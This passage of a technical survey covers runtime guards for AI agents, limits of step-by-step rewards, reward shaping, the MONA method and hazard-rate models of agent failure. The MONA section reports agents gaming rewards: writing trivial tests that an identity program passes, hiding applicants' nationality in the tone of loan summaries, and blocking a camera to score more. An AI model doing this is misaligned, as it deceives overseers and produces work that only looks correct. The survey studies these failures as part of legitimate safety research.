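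ContrAgent checks each rule separately, so it can miss a conflict between them. Suppose one rule requires the agent to eventually confirm every refund, and another forbids it from sending messages after a fraud alert. If the agent issues a refund after an alert, it can no longer obey both rules, but neither rule on its own is violated until the session ends. ContrAgent tests in advance whether all its rules can be satisfied together, but these two pass because an agent that issues no refunds satisfies both. A shield built for the two rules jointly would block the refund.

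#### Pushing the agent towards its goal

*MENTOR* (Anand, Chatzi and colleagues, 2026) addresses the problem that blocking an agent's actions isn't enough to get a task done. In its main example, an agent books business trips under a manual that requires it to check the distance before booking and forbids flights of less than 500 kilometres. Both rules allow the agent to check the distance and then stop, and some of the agents tested never booked anything. MENTOR therefore treats the booking as an *open duty*. While a duty is open, MENTOR suggests a call that would make progress and doesn't let the agent declare the task done.

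If MENTOR has access to the model's probabilities for the next piece of text, it can also boost the probability of calls that make progress. The boost grows each time the agent calls something else. Suppose it starts at 0.1 and grows by 0.1 each time, and the model would otherwise never choose the booking call. In the simplest case, where the call's name is a single piece of text, the probability of booking is 0.1/1.1, or 9 per cent, at the first call, 33 per cent at the fifth and 50 per cent at the tenth. The agent has a 1.5 per cent chance of making ten calls without trying to book, and no chance of putting it off forever if it keeps making calls. For an agent that runs continuously, the boost matters more than the refusal to let it finish, because the agent may never ask to finish.

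Anand and colleagues count a task as a success only if the agent gets it right in all five attempts. With GPT-5.4 mini and text feedback alone, MENTOR raised the success rate from 34 to 61 per cent on airline tasks and from 21 to 40 per cent on shop tasks. With Claude Haiku 4.5, the success rate on shop tasks rose only from 23 to 26 per cent, a gain within the margin of error. In tests with other models, MENTOR generally did better than earlier guards, including AgentSpec, under which agents often kept repeating the same blocked call.

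Language models write the formal version of the manual that MENTOR enforces, and they check it against examples they also wrote. Anand and colleagues acknowledge that this doesn't prove the translation correct. MENTOR also relies on a language model to interpret tool results that come as ordinary text. It can't check what the agent says to people, so Anand and colleagues consider it unsuitable for agents that have to talk to customers. After a preset number of calls, MENTOR no longer stops the agent from finishing, so an agent that ignores the advice can still end the session without booking anything.

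## Can rewards given step by step produce the long-run behaviour that is wanted?

Monitors and shields restrain an agent that already has a policy, whereas reinforcement learning shapes the policy by training the agent to collect as much reward as it can. The designer sets a reward for each stage and hopes that the total will favour the right behaviour over the whole run, but for some kinds of behaviour no choice of rewards will do this.

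### What single-stage rewards can express

A *Markov reward* depends only on the present state and action, and perhaps the next state. In *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (2021), Abel, Dabney and colleagues consider tasks that a designer describes as a set of acceptable policies, a ranking of policies or a ranking of finite histories. For each kind of description, they find tasks that no Markov reward can capture.

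One of their examples needs only two states and two actions. Suppose a cleaning robot alternates between the kitchen and the hall, spending an hour in each, and either mops or sweeps. Its owner wants it to mop exactly one of the two rooms, always the same one, but doesn't care which. A policy's value is the sum of what it earns in the kitchen and what it earns in the hall, so

V(mop, sweep) + V(sweep, mop) = V(mop, mop) + V(sweep, sweep),

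where the first action is for the kitchen and the second for the hall. Both sides contain the same four amounts. If the two policies on the left are optimal, the two on the right must be optimal too, although the owner wants neither. The owner can't even make both acceptable policies better than both unacceptable ones, because the two sides would no longer be equal. "Always move in the same direction" fails on a grid for a similar reason.

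It is easier to find a reward that makes one particular policy optimal. Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh, in *Utility Theory for Sequential Decision Making* (2022), point out that if the policy is deterministic and uses only the present state, a reward of +1 for the action it would take and −1 for any other is enough. But to write this reward, the designer must already know what the agent should do in every state.

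For a finite environment, Abel and colleagues give an efficient algorithm that finds a suitable reward or reports that none exists. When the task is a set of acceptable policies, the algorithm compares them only with policies that differ from one of them in a single action. These comparisons are enough when the discount factor is below 1, for the same reason that the test of single changes works. However, a task may be expressible in each of two environments even though no single reward works in both.

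#### When is a goal equivalent to a reward?

Richard Sutton's *reward hypothesis* claims that we can think of all goals and purposes as maximising the expected sum of a reward signal. In *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022) work out which conditions a goal must meet for this to hold. They treat a goal as a preference between finite histories, or between lotteries over them. They count one policy as at least as good as another if, from some stage on, the histories it produces are always at least as good as the other's.

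Four of the conditions are the standard ones for expected utility. The preference must cover every pair of lotteries, and it can't rank A above B, B above C, and C above A. Mixing the same third option into two lotteries must not change which is better. If one option ranks between two others, some lottery over those two must be exactly as good as the middle option.

The fifth condition is new. Suppose one continuation is better than another by some amount. If we put the same stage in front of both, the difference may shrink or stay the same, but it can't change sign. The factor by which it shrinks may depend on what happened at that stage, and it acts as a discount factor. Bowling and colleagues prove that a preference meets all five conditions if and only if there are a Markov reward r and a discount γ such that

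value of a history = r(first stage) + γ(first stage) × value of the rest.

The cleaning task violates the fifth condition because the choice made in the first stage reverses the ranking of the options in the second. After mopping the kitchen, it is better to sweep the hall, but after sweeping the kitchen, it is better to mop the hall.

Skalse and Abate, in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* (2024), study three classes of task and find that Markov rewards cannot express most tasks in each class. *Multi-objective* tasks involve several rewards that the agent must balance, for instance by raising whichever is lowest. *Modal* tasks concern what the agent could do, such as always being able to get back to its dock. *Risk-sensitive* tasks depend on the spread of possible totals as well as their average. For example, an owner who values a total of *x* at √*x* prefers a certain total of 2,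 worth 1.41, to an even chance of 1 or 3, which has the same expected total but is worth only 1.37 on average.

### Rewards with a memory

The first four conditions are enough if the reward can depend on the whole history. Bowling and colleagues set the reward for each stage to the change in the value of the history. For the cautious owner, this is √(total after the stage) − √(total before it), and these differences add up to the square root of the final total. However, the agent, or whoever rewards it, may have to remember everything that has happened.

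A *reward machine* has finitely many internal states, so it needs only limited memory. It changes state according to what happens at each stage and gives a reward that can depend on its state. For the cleaning task, the machine records whether the robot mopped or swept the last room and gives a reward of 1 if the robot does the opposite in the next. A robot that mops one room and sweeps the other gets 1 every hour after the first, while one that treats both rooms alike gets nothing. For "always move in the same direction", the machine records the first direction and rewards the agent for repeating it.

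If the agent can observe the machine's internal state, it again faces an ordinary but larger Markov decision process. No reward machine can fully fix the cautious owner's task if the total can grow without limit, because a finite machine can't record every possible total.

### Rewards for requirements on endless runs

Memory doesn't solve the problem of adding up rewards over an endless run. Suppose an office agent must return to its user infinitely often and has to choose one of three servers to run on permanently.

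- Server A works with probability 0.9, and then the agent returns every tenth stage forever. Otherwise it never returns.
- Server B works with probability 0.2, and then the agent returns at every stage forever. Otherwise it never returns.
- Server C lets the agent return at every stage, but after each return there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that the server fails permanently.

Server A is clearly best for this requirement, and server C is certain to violate it eventually. But if each return earns a reward of 1, the expected average reward is higher on server B (0.2) than on server A (0.09). *Omega-Regular Objectives in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Hahn et al., 2018) says that for such requirements "the frequency of reward collected is not what matters."

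They first turn the requirement into a *Büchi automaton*, a machine with finitely many internal states, some of them marked, that reads the run stage by stage. The automaton accepts a run if it passes through marked states infinitely often while reading it. In our example, the marked state means "the agent has just returned". The requirements these automata can express are called *ω-regular*, and they include everything linear temporal logic can express.

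Some automata have to guess what will happen later in a run. For example, an automaton checking that the agent eventually stops sending messages guesses at some point that the last one has been sent, and rejects the run if another follows. *Omega-Regular Objectives in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* uses automata that make no more guesses after reaching a marked state. The agent can make the earlier guesses itself, as extra actions.

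The next step is to turn the marked states into rewards. Each time the automaton passes a marked state, the training run has a small probability, 1 − ζ, of ending with a reward of 1. Otherwise it continues with no reward. A run that passes marked states infinitely often is certain to receive the reward eventually, however rarely it passes them. The table shows the expected reward for two values of ζ.

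| Server | Chance of meeting the requirement | Payment with ζ = 0.99 | Payment with ζ = 0.9999 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| B | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| C | 0 | 0.91 | 0.09 |

With ζ = 0.99, the agent chooses server C, because it will probably receive the reward before the server fails. With ζ = 0.9999, it makes the right choice. In any finite problem, a ζ close enough to 1 gives a policy with the best chance of meeting the requirement. How close it must be depends on the environment, much as it does for the discount factor in Blackwell optimality.

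A high ζ makes learning slow. With ζ = 0.9999, an agent on server A has to return 10,000 times on average before it receives a reward, which takes about 100,000 stages. Hahn, Perez and colleagues (2020), in *Reward Shaping for Reinforcement Learning with Omega-Regular Objectives*, identify these late rewards as the main drawback and propose a scheme equivalent to a "biased" kind of discounting. We can get the same totals without the wait by giving a reward of 1 − ζ for the first return, ζ(1 − ζ) for the second, ζ²(1 − ζ) for the third, and so on. Infinitely many returns then earn a total of 1. Unlike ordinary discounting, this reduces later rewards only when the agent returns, so a long gap between returns does not lower the total.

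A designer may also want the agent to earn ordinary rewards while it meets the requirement. *Omega-Regular Reward Machines* (2023) combines a Büchi requirement with a discounted reward. If the requirement is weighted heavily enough, the agent maximises its chance of meeting it and uses the discounted reward only to choose among the policies that maximise that chance.

#### Learning from a finite amount of data

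These translations specify what the agent should maximise, but the agent still has to learn how. In *On the (In)Tractability of Reinforcement Learning for LTL Objectives* (2021), Yang, Littman and Carbin ask when an agent can find a nearly optimal policy with high probability in every environment, using a number of samples that depends only on the environment's size and the required accuracy and confidence. They prove that this is possible for a requirement in linear temporal logic if and only if we can always determine whether a run meets it within some fixed number of stages. "Report by stage 100" qualifies, but "eventually report" and "never delete the backup" don't.

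For example, an agent may have to send a report eventually and choose permanently between two channels, X and Y. In one environment, each attempt through X succeeds with probability one in a billion, and Y never works. In the other, the channels are swapped. With unlimited attempts, the agent will eventually report with probability 1 if it chooses the working channel and 0 if it doesn't. But if it first tests each channel a million times, there is a 99.9 per cent chance that every test fails. The two environments then look identical to the agent, so in at least one of them it will pick the useless channel half the time or more. More tests don't help, because the designer of the environments can always choose a smaller probability of success.

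If the deadline were stage 100, the choice would hardly matter, because even the right channel would succeed by then only once in ten million runs. The same example applies to the goal "never delete the backup" if we replace each success with a deletion. One channel then eventually deletes the backup and the other never does, but the agent can't tell which is which. A monitor can recognise a deletion when it happens, but that doesn't help an agent learn in advance which policy will avoid one.

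The agent can do better if it knows more about the environment. For example, if it knows that a working channel succeeds at least once in a thousand attempts, about 6,900 tests are enough to detect one with 99.9 per cent probability. The designer can also require success only in the limit. *Reinforcement Learning with LTL and ω-Regular Objectives* (Le and colleagues, 2024) translates ω-regular requirements into average reward and gives an algorithm that learns optimal policies in the limit. As with other asymptotic guarantees, the designer can't use this one to work out when the agent will be good enough.

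The translation uses reward machines because rewards without memory are not enough in general. In the server problem, for example, a machine could give a reward of 1 at each stage if the agent has returned within the last ten. The expected average reward is then 0.9 on server A, 0.2 on server B and 0 on server C, equal to the chances of meeting the requirement. This machine works only because we know that ten stages are enough for a return. *Average Reward Reinforcement Learning for Omega-Regular and Mean-Payoff Objectives* (2025) also uses average reward for continuing tasks, and considers ordinary average-reward goals alongside ω-regular ones.

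### Hints that don't change the goal

Rewards can define a task, but Abel and colleagues note that they can also serve as "bread crumbs" that help an agent learn it. Adding such hints, called *reward shaping*, can distort the task. If a designer rewards a robot for every metre it moves towards its dock but does not penalise it for moving away, the robot can collect unlimited reward by driving back and forth.

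In 1999 Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell described a form of shaping that avoids this. The designer gives each state s a number Φ(s), called its *potential*, which might measure how close the state is to the goal. When the agent moves from s to s′, it receives an extra reward of γΦ(s′) − Φ(s). Over T stages, the discounted extra rewards add up to

[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] + … + γ^(*T*−1)[γΦ(s_(*T*+1)) − Φ(s_*T*)].

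Each potential between the first and the last appears twice, with the same weight but opposite signs. After these cancel, the sum is

γ^*T* Φ(s_(*T*+1)) − Φ(s₁).

The start term, −Φ(s₁), is the same for every policy, so it can't change which policy is best. The tail term depends on where the agent is after T stages. It tends to zero if γ is below 1 and the potentials are bounded, and it is zero if every run ends in a state with potential 0. In either case, shaping leaves the ranking of policies unchanged. For average reward, bounded potentials don't change the ranking either, because we divide the sum by T.

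A nonzero tail can change what the agent does. Suppose the robot vacuum cleaner has a low battery, its owner will throw it away after this hour, and γ = 1. It should clean, which earns 0.4. The designer then adds a potential of 1 for a full battery and 0 for a low one. Cleaning still earns 0.4, but docking earns 0 + 1 − 0 = 1, so the robot spends its last hour charging. Setting the potential to 0 once the run is over would fix this.

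An endless run has no last stage at which to set the potential to zero. Suppose an agent earns 10 for submitting a report and can revise the draft as often as it likes beforehand. The designer sets γ = 1 and gives the draft a potential of 20(1 − (1/2)^*n*) after *n* revisions, and 0 after submission. An agent that submits loses all the accumulated potential, so its total is 10 however many revisions it made. If it revises forever, it never loses that potential, and its total approaches 20. Shaping has made endless revision score higher than submitting, even though the potential never exceeds 20.

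Discounting removes this advantage. With γ = 0.99, an agent whose potential is close to 20 loses about 0.2 for every further revision, and in the long run these losses cancel everything it gained from earlier revisions.

Even a perfect potential can fail without discounting. If Φ is the optimal value V*, the expected shaped reward for an action is r + γE V*(s′) − V*(s), which is minus the action's loss. The agent then learns immediately whether an action was a mistake, without planning ahead. But in version A of the button problem with γ = 1, waiting earns 0 + 1 − 1 = 0 and pressing earns 1 + 0 − 1 = 0. Neither action has a loss, so an agent maximising the shaped rewards may never press the button.

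### Outcomes, steps and approval

Designers of language-model agents have to decide what to reward during long tasks. An *outcome reward* is a score for the final result only. This lets the agent discover methods the designer didn't think of, but it is hard to tell from the score which of its many actions helped. An agent with no fixed end may also have no final result to score.

With *step rewards*, an overseer scores each action. Jonathan Uesato and colleagues proposed this kind of feedback in 2022 to encourage sound reasoning as well as correct answers. But an agent that learns to maximise the sum of its rewards may still take a step because it makes later rewards easier to get. *MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) calls this *multi-step reward hacking* if the agent gets a high total through an undesired strategy in which at least two steps were necessary and neither was sufficient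 alone.

Their method, *myopic optimization with non-myopic approval*, changes what the agent maximises. When ordinary reinforcement learning evaluates the action at stage *i*, it uses

rᵢ + γrᵢ₊₁ + γ²rᵢ₊₂ + …

MONA uses

rᵢ + Aᵢ,

where Aᵢ is an overseer's judgement of how useful the action will be later. The overseer must make this judgement without seeing how the action turns out. In a blog post about the work, also titled *MONA*, Farquhar, Lindner and Shah describe this as getting foresight from the reward instead of from optimisation. The agent can still carry out long plans, but training only favours steps whose usefulness the overseer can see.

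A causal analysis in the paper shows that training gives a MONA agent no incentive to influence later states or rewards. The agent still has an incentive to influence the overseer's judgement of the current step.

MONA resembles shaping with the potential Φ = V*. Farquhar and colleagues prove that if the approval Aᵢ is the expected optimal value of the next state, choosing the best single step at every stage gives an optimal policy. If Aᵢ is the value of continuing with some expert's policy, the MONA agent does at least as well as the expert. These proofs are for a model with a last stage. In the endless version of button A without discounting, perfect approval, like a perfect potential, leaves waiting and pressing tied, though a small penalty for delay would break the tie.

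#### Three experiments

In the first experiment, Gemini 1.5 Flash, a small language model from 2024, wrote ten tests for a programming problem and then a program to pass them. The overseer rewarded tests for being valid and correct, but not for covering the problem well. With ordinary reinforcement learning, the model learned to write tests that were trivial to pass. For a problem about sorting a list, it wrote the same test ten times, using a list that was already sorted, and then a program that returned its input unchanged. The MONA agent received lower rewards in training but did better on tests that neither agent had seen. Farquhar and colleagues ran each method ten times. They had to prompt the model to act as a bad programmer, because otherwise it was too good at these problems for training to improve it.

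The second experiment used invented loan applications. The model summarised an application without mentioning the applicant's nationality, then decided whether to grant the loan using only the summary. The applications were designed so that nationality always predicted the right decision and cash flow predicted it 70 per cent of the time. With a reward of 1 for a right decision and −1 for a wrong one, an agent that ignores nationality can earn an average reward of at most 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4.

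The MONA agent scored about 0.4, while the ordinary agent scored close to 1. A second model found almost no references to nationality in the summaries, but the ordinary agent had learned to describe the same facts more negatively for English applicants, whose loans it was supposed to reject, than for Welsh ones. When the experimenters changed only the nationality on an application, the ordinary agent's performance fell sharply and the MONA agent's did not.

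Both agents received the same step rewards, so the difference came from how training used them. This is direct evidence that scoring each step doesn't prevent multi-step hacking if the agent also learns to maximise the sum. But the two language-model tasks had only two steps each, far fewer than an agent would take if it ran for weeks.

The third experiment used a simple grid world with longer runs, of up to 50 steps. An agent earns 1 for each box it pushes into a hole, and a camera ends the run when it sees this. The designer wants the agent to push in one box, but the agent can earn more by blocking the camera with a box and then pushing in two. Heath (2026), in *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, calculates how often each agent did this from data that Farquhar and colleagues released, and adds a small experiment in which the approval comes from a trained classifier.

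| Training | Blocked the camera | Did as intended |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 91.5% | 7.7% |
| MONA with exact approval | 0.0% | 99.9% |
| MONA with learned approval, best run | 0.0% | 11.9% |

The exact approval came from a policy that already solved the task as intended, which a designer wouldn't normally have. The learned approval is more realistic, but the agent that used it trained for only 1,536 steps, compared with about a million for the others. Heath cautions that this agent may have avoided hacking only because it rarely managed to do anything. Most of his results also come from single runs, so it is still unclear whether learned approval can be both safe and useful.

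#### Where should the approval come from?

Reward hacking can return if the approval depends on actual outcomes. Farquhar and colleagues tested this with the loan applications. They had a fixed copy of the model make a decision from each summary and used the result as approval for that summary. The agent soon learned to convey nationality through its tone, which influenced the copy's decisions. At the extreme, an overseer who waits until the run ends and approves steps according to the final reward has recreated ordinary reinforcement learning.

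A very good forecast can cause the same trouble. Suppose the overseer asks a prediction market whether a summary will lead to a high reward. Traders who notice the hidden nationality will correctly predict that it will, and the overseer will approve the summary without knowing why. At the other extreme, the overseer can approve only steps that would help if the overseer had to finish the task. This is among the safest options, but it limits the agent to plans that the overseer could carry out. Farquhar and colleagues usually prefer a middle course, in which the overseer predicts how useful a step will be if the agent continues.

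This middle course can reproduce the procrastination paradox with button A, because an overseer who trusts the agent to press the button later may approve of waiting at every stage. To avoid this, the overseer has to treat a long record of waiting as a reason to stop approving.

#### The cost of looking one step ahead

MONA deliberately gives up some performance. In 2016 the Go program AlphaGo played a move against Lee Sedol that experts first took for a blunder and later recognised as brilliant. Farquhar and colleagues say such a move would be difficult or impossible to learn with MONA, because no human overseer would have approved it in advance. In Go the final result is a reliable measure of success, so the restriction would reduce performance a lot for little benefit. It makes more sense when an agent can get a high score without doing what the designer wants. In early 2025 Farquhar and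 colleagues did not recommend MONA for the systems of the time, but thought it might become necessary once agents could hide their hacks from human overseers.

A compromise is to let the agent optimise over the next few steps and rely on approval after that. In the grid world, a longer horizon made the agent more likely to solve the task, especially if the approval was noisy, but also more likely to block the camera. Looking further ahead can also reduce the total reward. Suppose one path gives rewards of 1, then −10, then 100, and another gives −1, then 10, then −100. An agent that looks one step ahead takes the first path and gets a total of 91. An agent that looks two steps ahead takes the second and gets −91.

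MONA also doesn't prevent hacks that fit within a single step. In the programming experiment, some agents wrote programs that recognised each test and returned the expected answer. The designer therefore has to keep each step small enough for the overseer to judge, and too small to do unacceptable harm. Even then, Farquhar and colleagues concede that a path to disaster might look best to the overseer at each step. Training wouldn't have led the agent to look for such a path, but it wouldn't stop the agent from following one.

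## How do small chances of failure at each step add up?

A trained agent will get some steps wrong, however well a designer chooses the rewards. Suppose it has a 1 per cent chance of failing at each stage, and a single failure ruins the run. Its chance of getting through 100 stages is then 0.99^100, or about 37 per cent, and its chance of getting through 1,000 is about 0.004 per cent.

### Multiplying the chances

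The *hazard rate* h_t is the chance that the agent fails at stage t, given that it hasn't failed before. The chance of surviving T stages is therefore

S(T) = (1 − h₁)(1 − h₂) … (1 − h_T).

This formula holds even when failures at different stages are dependent, because each hazard rate is conditional on survival up to that stage. If an agent gets more confused as it goes on, its hazard rates rise.

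If an agent that has not yet failed has the same chance h above zero of failing at each stage, its probability of surviving T stages is S(T) = (1 − h)^T. This tends to zero as T grows, so the agent eventually fails with probability 1. Lowering h only delays the failure. When h is 1 per cent, half of all runs have failed by stage 69. When h is one in a million, it takes about 693,000 stages for half to fail.

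An agent has some chance of never failing if and only if its hazard rates have a finite sum and none of them is 1. If the sum is finite, the hazard rates from some stage on add up to less than 1/2. The chance of a failure from that stage on can't exceed their sum, so an agent that reaches the stage has a better than even chance of never failing. It has some chance of reaching the stage because no hazard rate is 1. If the sum is infinite, the agent has no chance of never failing, because 1 − h is never more than e^(−h), so S(T) is at most e^(−(h₁ + … + h_T)), which tends to zero.

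With h_t = 1/(t + 1)², the sum is finite, and the agent never fails in half of all runs. The calculation is the same as for the agent that presses its button with this probability at each stage. With h_t = 1/(t + 1), the product is

1/2 × 2/3 × 3/4 × … × T/(T + 1) = 1/(T + 1),

which tends to zero. This agent's hazard rate is below 0.1 per cent after 1,000 stages and keeps falling, but the agent is still certain to fail. At any late stage, it has about an even chance of lasting twice as long as it already has. The average time to failure is infinite, although every run ends in failure.

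### Falling hazards or repair

An agent that has to run forever without failing must therefore become more reliable without limit, and quickly enough that its hazard rates add up to a finite total. If its hazard rate starts at 1 per cent and halves at every stage, the rates add up to 2 per cent, so it has at least a 98 per cent chance of never failing. Dreier made the same point about Eve's tiny slips. But hardware faults and changes in the environment usually keep the hazard rate above some minimum, and any minimum above zero makes eventual failure certain.

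The alternative is to make failures repairable. Suppose a working agent breaks down with probability 0.01 at each stage, and a broken one has a 0.2 chance of working again at the next stage. In the long run, the agent works for 0.2/(0.2 + 0.01), or about 95 per cent, of the time. Without repairs, that share would be zero.

However, every breakdown has to be repairable. If one breakdown in a thousand is permanent, the agent has a constant hazard rate of 1 in 100,000 for permanent failure and lasts 100,000 working stages on average. So an owner can accept a constant rate of repairable failures, but the hazard rates for permanent failures must still add up to a finite sum.

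### When one mistake leads to the next

Hazard rates can also rise during a run, because a mistake may take the agent into situations that its training didn't cover. The classic analysis concerns *imitation learning*, in which a program learns from records of an expert's behaviour. Suppose a program learns to drive from recordings of a careful driver. In situations like those on the recordings, it makes a mistake with probability ε. The recordings never show a car drifting off the road, so after a mistake the program may do anything, and in the worst case it never recovers. The chance that it has gone wrong by stage t is at most tε, so the expected number of bad stages is at most

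ε + 2ε + … + Tε = εT(T + 1)/2.

If ε is one in ten thousand, the limit is about 0.5 bad stages in a run of 100 and about 50 in a run of 1,000, so a run ten times as long can have a hundred times as many bad stages. Stéphane Ross and Drew Bagnell published a quadratic bound of this kind in 2010. A year later, with Geoffrey Gordon, they proposed letting the program drive and having the expert say what it should have done in the situations it got into. Training then covers the program's own mistakes, and the loss grows only in proportion to T, provided that the expert could recover quickly from those mistakes.

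Later theory suggests that the quadratic bound is too pessimistic, even for learning from recordings alone. Dylan Foster, Adam Block and Dipendra Misra argued in 2024 that the bound comes from measuring mistakes one stage at a time instead of over whole runs. Suppose, for example, that the expert always does the same thing in the same situation, and the program chooses among 1,000 possible rules, one of which is the expert's. It picks a rule that agrees with all of 10,000 recorded runs. A rule that departs from the expert in at least one run in a thousand has at most a 0.0045 per cent chance of agreeing with every recording, so the chance that any such rule passes is below 5 per cent. The program therefore very probably matches the expert throughout more than 99.9 per cent of runs, whether they last 10 stages or 10,000. One departure can still spoil the rest of a run, so the loss may grow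 with T, but not with T². A richer set of possible rules would require more recordings.

#### Language models that copy their own mistakes

Language models also learn largely by imitation, since much of their training is predicting how a text continues. In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) tested whether this makes errors multiply. They gave models a list of five-letter words, each with a number between −99 and 99. In each turn, the model received one word, looked up its number and added it to a running total. The task required no planning or outside knowledge.

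All but the two smallest models got the first turn right almost every time. But even for the best of them, Qwen3-32B, the chance of an error-free run fell below 50 per cent within 15 turns. With a constant accuracy of 99 per cent per turn, that would have taken 69 turns.

Sinha and colleagues looked for the cause by rewriting the record of earlier turns to contain a chosen share of wrong answers. The more errors they put in, the less accurate the models were at turn 100, an effect they call *self-conditioning*. Long records reduced accuracy even when they contained no errors. The largest models almost overcame that problem, but they didn't overcome self-conditioning.

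Models that reason in writing before they answer did much better. At turn 100, the reasoning versions of Qwen3 were as accurate after a record full of wrong answers as after a correct one. Sinha and colleagues suggest that reinforcement learning may have trained these models to succeed at tasks rather than to continue the text in front of them. Another possible reason is that the models no longer see their earlier reasoning. Deleting old turns from the record also helped models that don't reason in writing, but asking them to check their answers didn't fully solve the problem.

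In a separate test, models had to add many numbers in a single turn. GPT-5 managed 2,176 with at least 80 per cent accuracy, and Claude Sonnet 4, the next best, managed 432. If the hazard rate were constant, these results would imply about one error in 10,000 steps and one in 1,900. The number of steps a model can complete is roughly proportional to one over its error rate, so at such low rates even small reductions in the error rate add many steps. The task is artificial, though, and a model gets no credit for noticing and correcting a mistake.

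### Do agents fail at a constant rate?

Evidence from more realistic tasks comes mainly from the research organisation METR, which gave AI agents 170 tasks, mostly in software, and measured each task's length by how long it takes people. An agent's *50 per cent horizon* is the task length at which it succeeds half the time.

*Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (Ord, 2025) proposed that an agent still on track has the same chance of failing in each minute of a task, measured by the time a human would take. Doubling the length of a task then squares the chance of success, and the 50 per cent horizon is the agent's half-life. This would make sense if a long task were a chain of short ones, all of which the agent has to get right. Ord's curve fitted the data about as well as METR's own, with one adjustable number instead of two. People did better on long tasks than a constant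 failure rate would predict, perhaps because they are better at correcting mistakes. They succeeded about half the time at 1.5 hours and more than 20 per cent of the time at 12 hours, where a constant rate implies 6 per cent.

A constant hazard rate also implies that an agent's 80 per cent horizon is about a third as long as its 50 per cent horizon. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) reports 80 per cent horizons that are between a quarter and a sixth as long. Ord withdrew his hypothesis in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* (February 2026), after a new analysis found that the hazard rate fell for every model. The analysis used *Weibull curves*, which allow the rate to rise or fall steadily. In these curves, the chance of surviving to length t is e^(−(t/λ)^κ), where λ sets the scale and κ the shape. The hazard rate is constant if κ = 1 and falls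 if κ is below 1. Ord gives a typical κ of 0.6 for AI agents and 0.37 for people.

*Task duration as a Bradley–Terry score* offers an explanation that doesn't use a hazard rate. Longer tasks are harder, as higher-rated chess players are harder to beat. In the simplest form of the model, the chance of success is a/(a + t), where t is the task's length and a is the agent's 50 per cent horizon. The table compares the three accounts for an agent with a 50 per cent horizon of one hour.

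| | Constant hazard | Falling hazard (κ = 0.6) | Difficulty rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success on a 2-hour task | 25% | 35% | 33% |
| Success on a 10-hour task | 0.1% | 6% | 9% |
| 80 per cent horizon | 19 minutes | 9 minutes | 15 minutes |
| 99 per cent horizon | 52 seconds | 3 seconds | 36 seconds |

The accounts differ most at very high reliability, where there is little data. For this reason, Ord calls 99 per cent horizons, the task lengths at which an agent succeeds 99 per cent of the time, "deeply uncertain". Under all three curves, the chance of never failing is zero, because even the hazard rates that fall over time add up to infinity.

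#### Different tasks can look like a falling hazard

The hazard rate can appear to fall even if it is constant on every task. Suppose half of all tasks are easy, with a 10 per cent chance of failure in each hour, and half are hard, with a 90 per cent chance. The average success rate is 50 per cent on one-hour tasks and (0.81 + 0.01)/2 = 41 per cent on two-hour tasks. Judging by these averages alone, the agent appears to have a 50 per cent chance of failing in the first hour but, if it survives that, only an 18 per cent chance of failing in the second. The apparent rate falls because hard tasks account for most of the early failures, so the tasks that survive the first hour are mostly easy.

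Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, proves that the curves fitted to METR's data can't show how the hazard rate changes within a task. A Weibull curve with κ below 1 could come from tasks with falling, constant or even rising hazard rates.

Zhao's solution is to run the same task twice. If the hazard rate is constant, two one-hour runs are as likely to both succeed as one two-hour run is to succeed. In the example, that probability is 41 per cent. If the hazard rate rises within tasks, both one-hour runs succeed more often than a single two-hour run does, and if it falls, they both succeed less often.

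None of Zhao's main estimates from METR's data shows a falling hazard rate. For the five most capable models in the older of two data releases, comparisons between runs from separate batches suggest that it rises. Results from the newer release are less clear, and no leading model shows a rise when Zhao uses only tasks that people were timed on.

These results rest on assumptions we can't confirm from the data. Repeated runs must be independent, and the mix of easy and hard tasks must be the same at every length. To read the results as a change within a task, we also have to assume that a two-hour task is like a one-hour task that goes on longer. If longer tasks involve harder problems from the start, the same data would mean that difficulty for the agent grows faster than the time humans need. Zhao concludes that researchers need to observe the same task at several lengths. Sinha and colleagues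 did this with their running totals, but only for a very simple task.

#### A wider test

*Beyond pass@1* (Khanal, Tao and Zhou, 2026) tested ten open-weight models in 23,392 runs on 396 tasks in software engineering, web research and document processing. With the basic setup, the average success rate was 76 per cent on tasks that take a human up to 5 minutes, 60 per cent on those that take 5 to 30 minutes, 51 per cent on those that take 30 to 120 minutes, and 52 per cent on longer ones.

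Khanal and colleagues' figures give little support to their conclusion that success falls faster than a constant failure rate would predict. They attribute the faster fall to one error making the next more likely. They treat a long task as about four times as long as a short one, so at a constant failure rate, a model that succeeds on 76 per cent of short tasks should succeed on 0.76⁴, or 33 per cent, of long ones. Eight of the ten models did better than predicted on long tasks. Six did worse than predicted on medium tasks, but average success didn't fall between long and very long tasks.

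They also report that the model GLM-4.5 Air stopped before finishing even the first part of 25 per cent of very long tasks, compared with 1 per cent of short ones. They take this as a sign that errors reinforce one another, but it could equally mean that very long tasks are harder from the start.

The kind of work mattered as much as its length. On a scale from 0 to 1 that gives credit for partly finished work, the average score fell from 0.90 on short tasks to 0.44 on very long ones in software engineering, but only from 0.74 to 0.71 in document processing. Some document tasks that take a person 45 to 60 minutes need only four to eight actions from an agent, so human time is a poor measure of how many chances the agent has to fail.

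*The Horizon Gap* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026) surveys 1,547 papers on long tasks and lists as an open question whether any general theory can predict reliability over long runs. It also reports that the same model can complete longer tasks with better software around it, so a hazard rate describes the whole system, not just the model. The constant rate is still a useful baseline, as Ord also suggested, but the evidence doesn't establish it as a law.

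### Voting on every step

Khanal and colleagues recommend splitting long tasks into short ones, and estimate that agents could then succeed on very long tasks almost as often as on short ones. Splitting alone can't do this, because the agent still has to complete every part. DeepSeek V3 succeeded on 92.9 per cent of short tasks, so it would complete four in a row only 74 per cent of the time. Without any splitting, it succeeded on 80 per cent of very long tasks. Splitting helps if the agent can detect a failed part and try again. With three independent attempts at each part and a perfect check, it would complete all four 99.9 per cent of the time.

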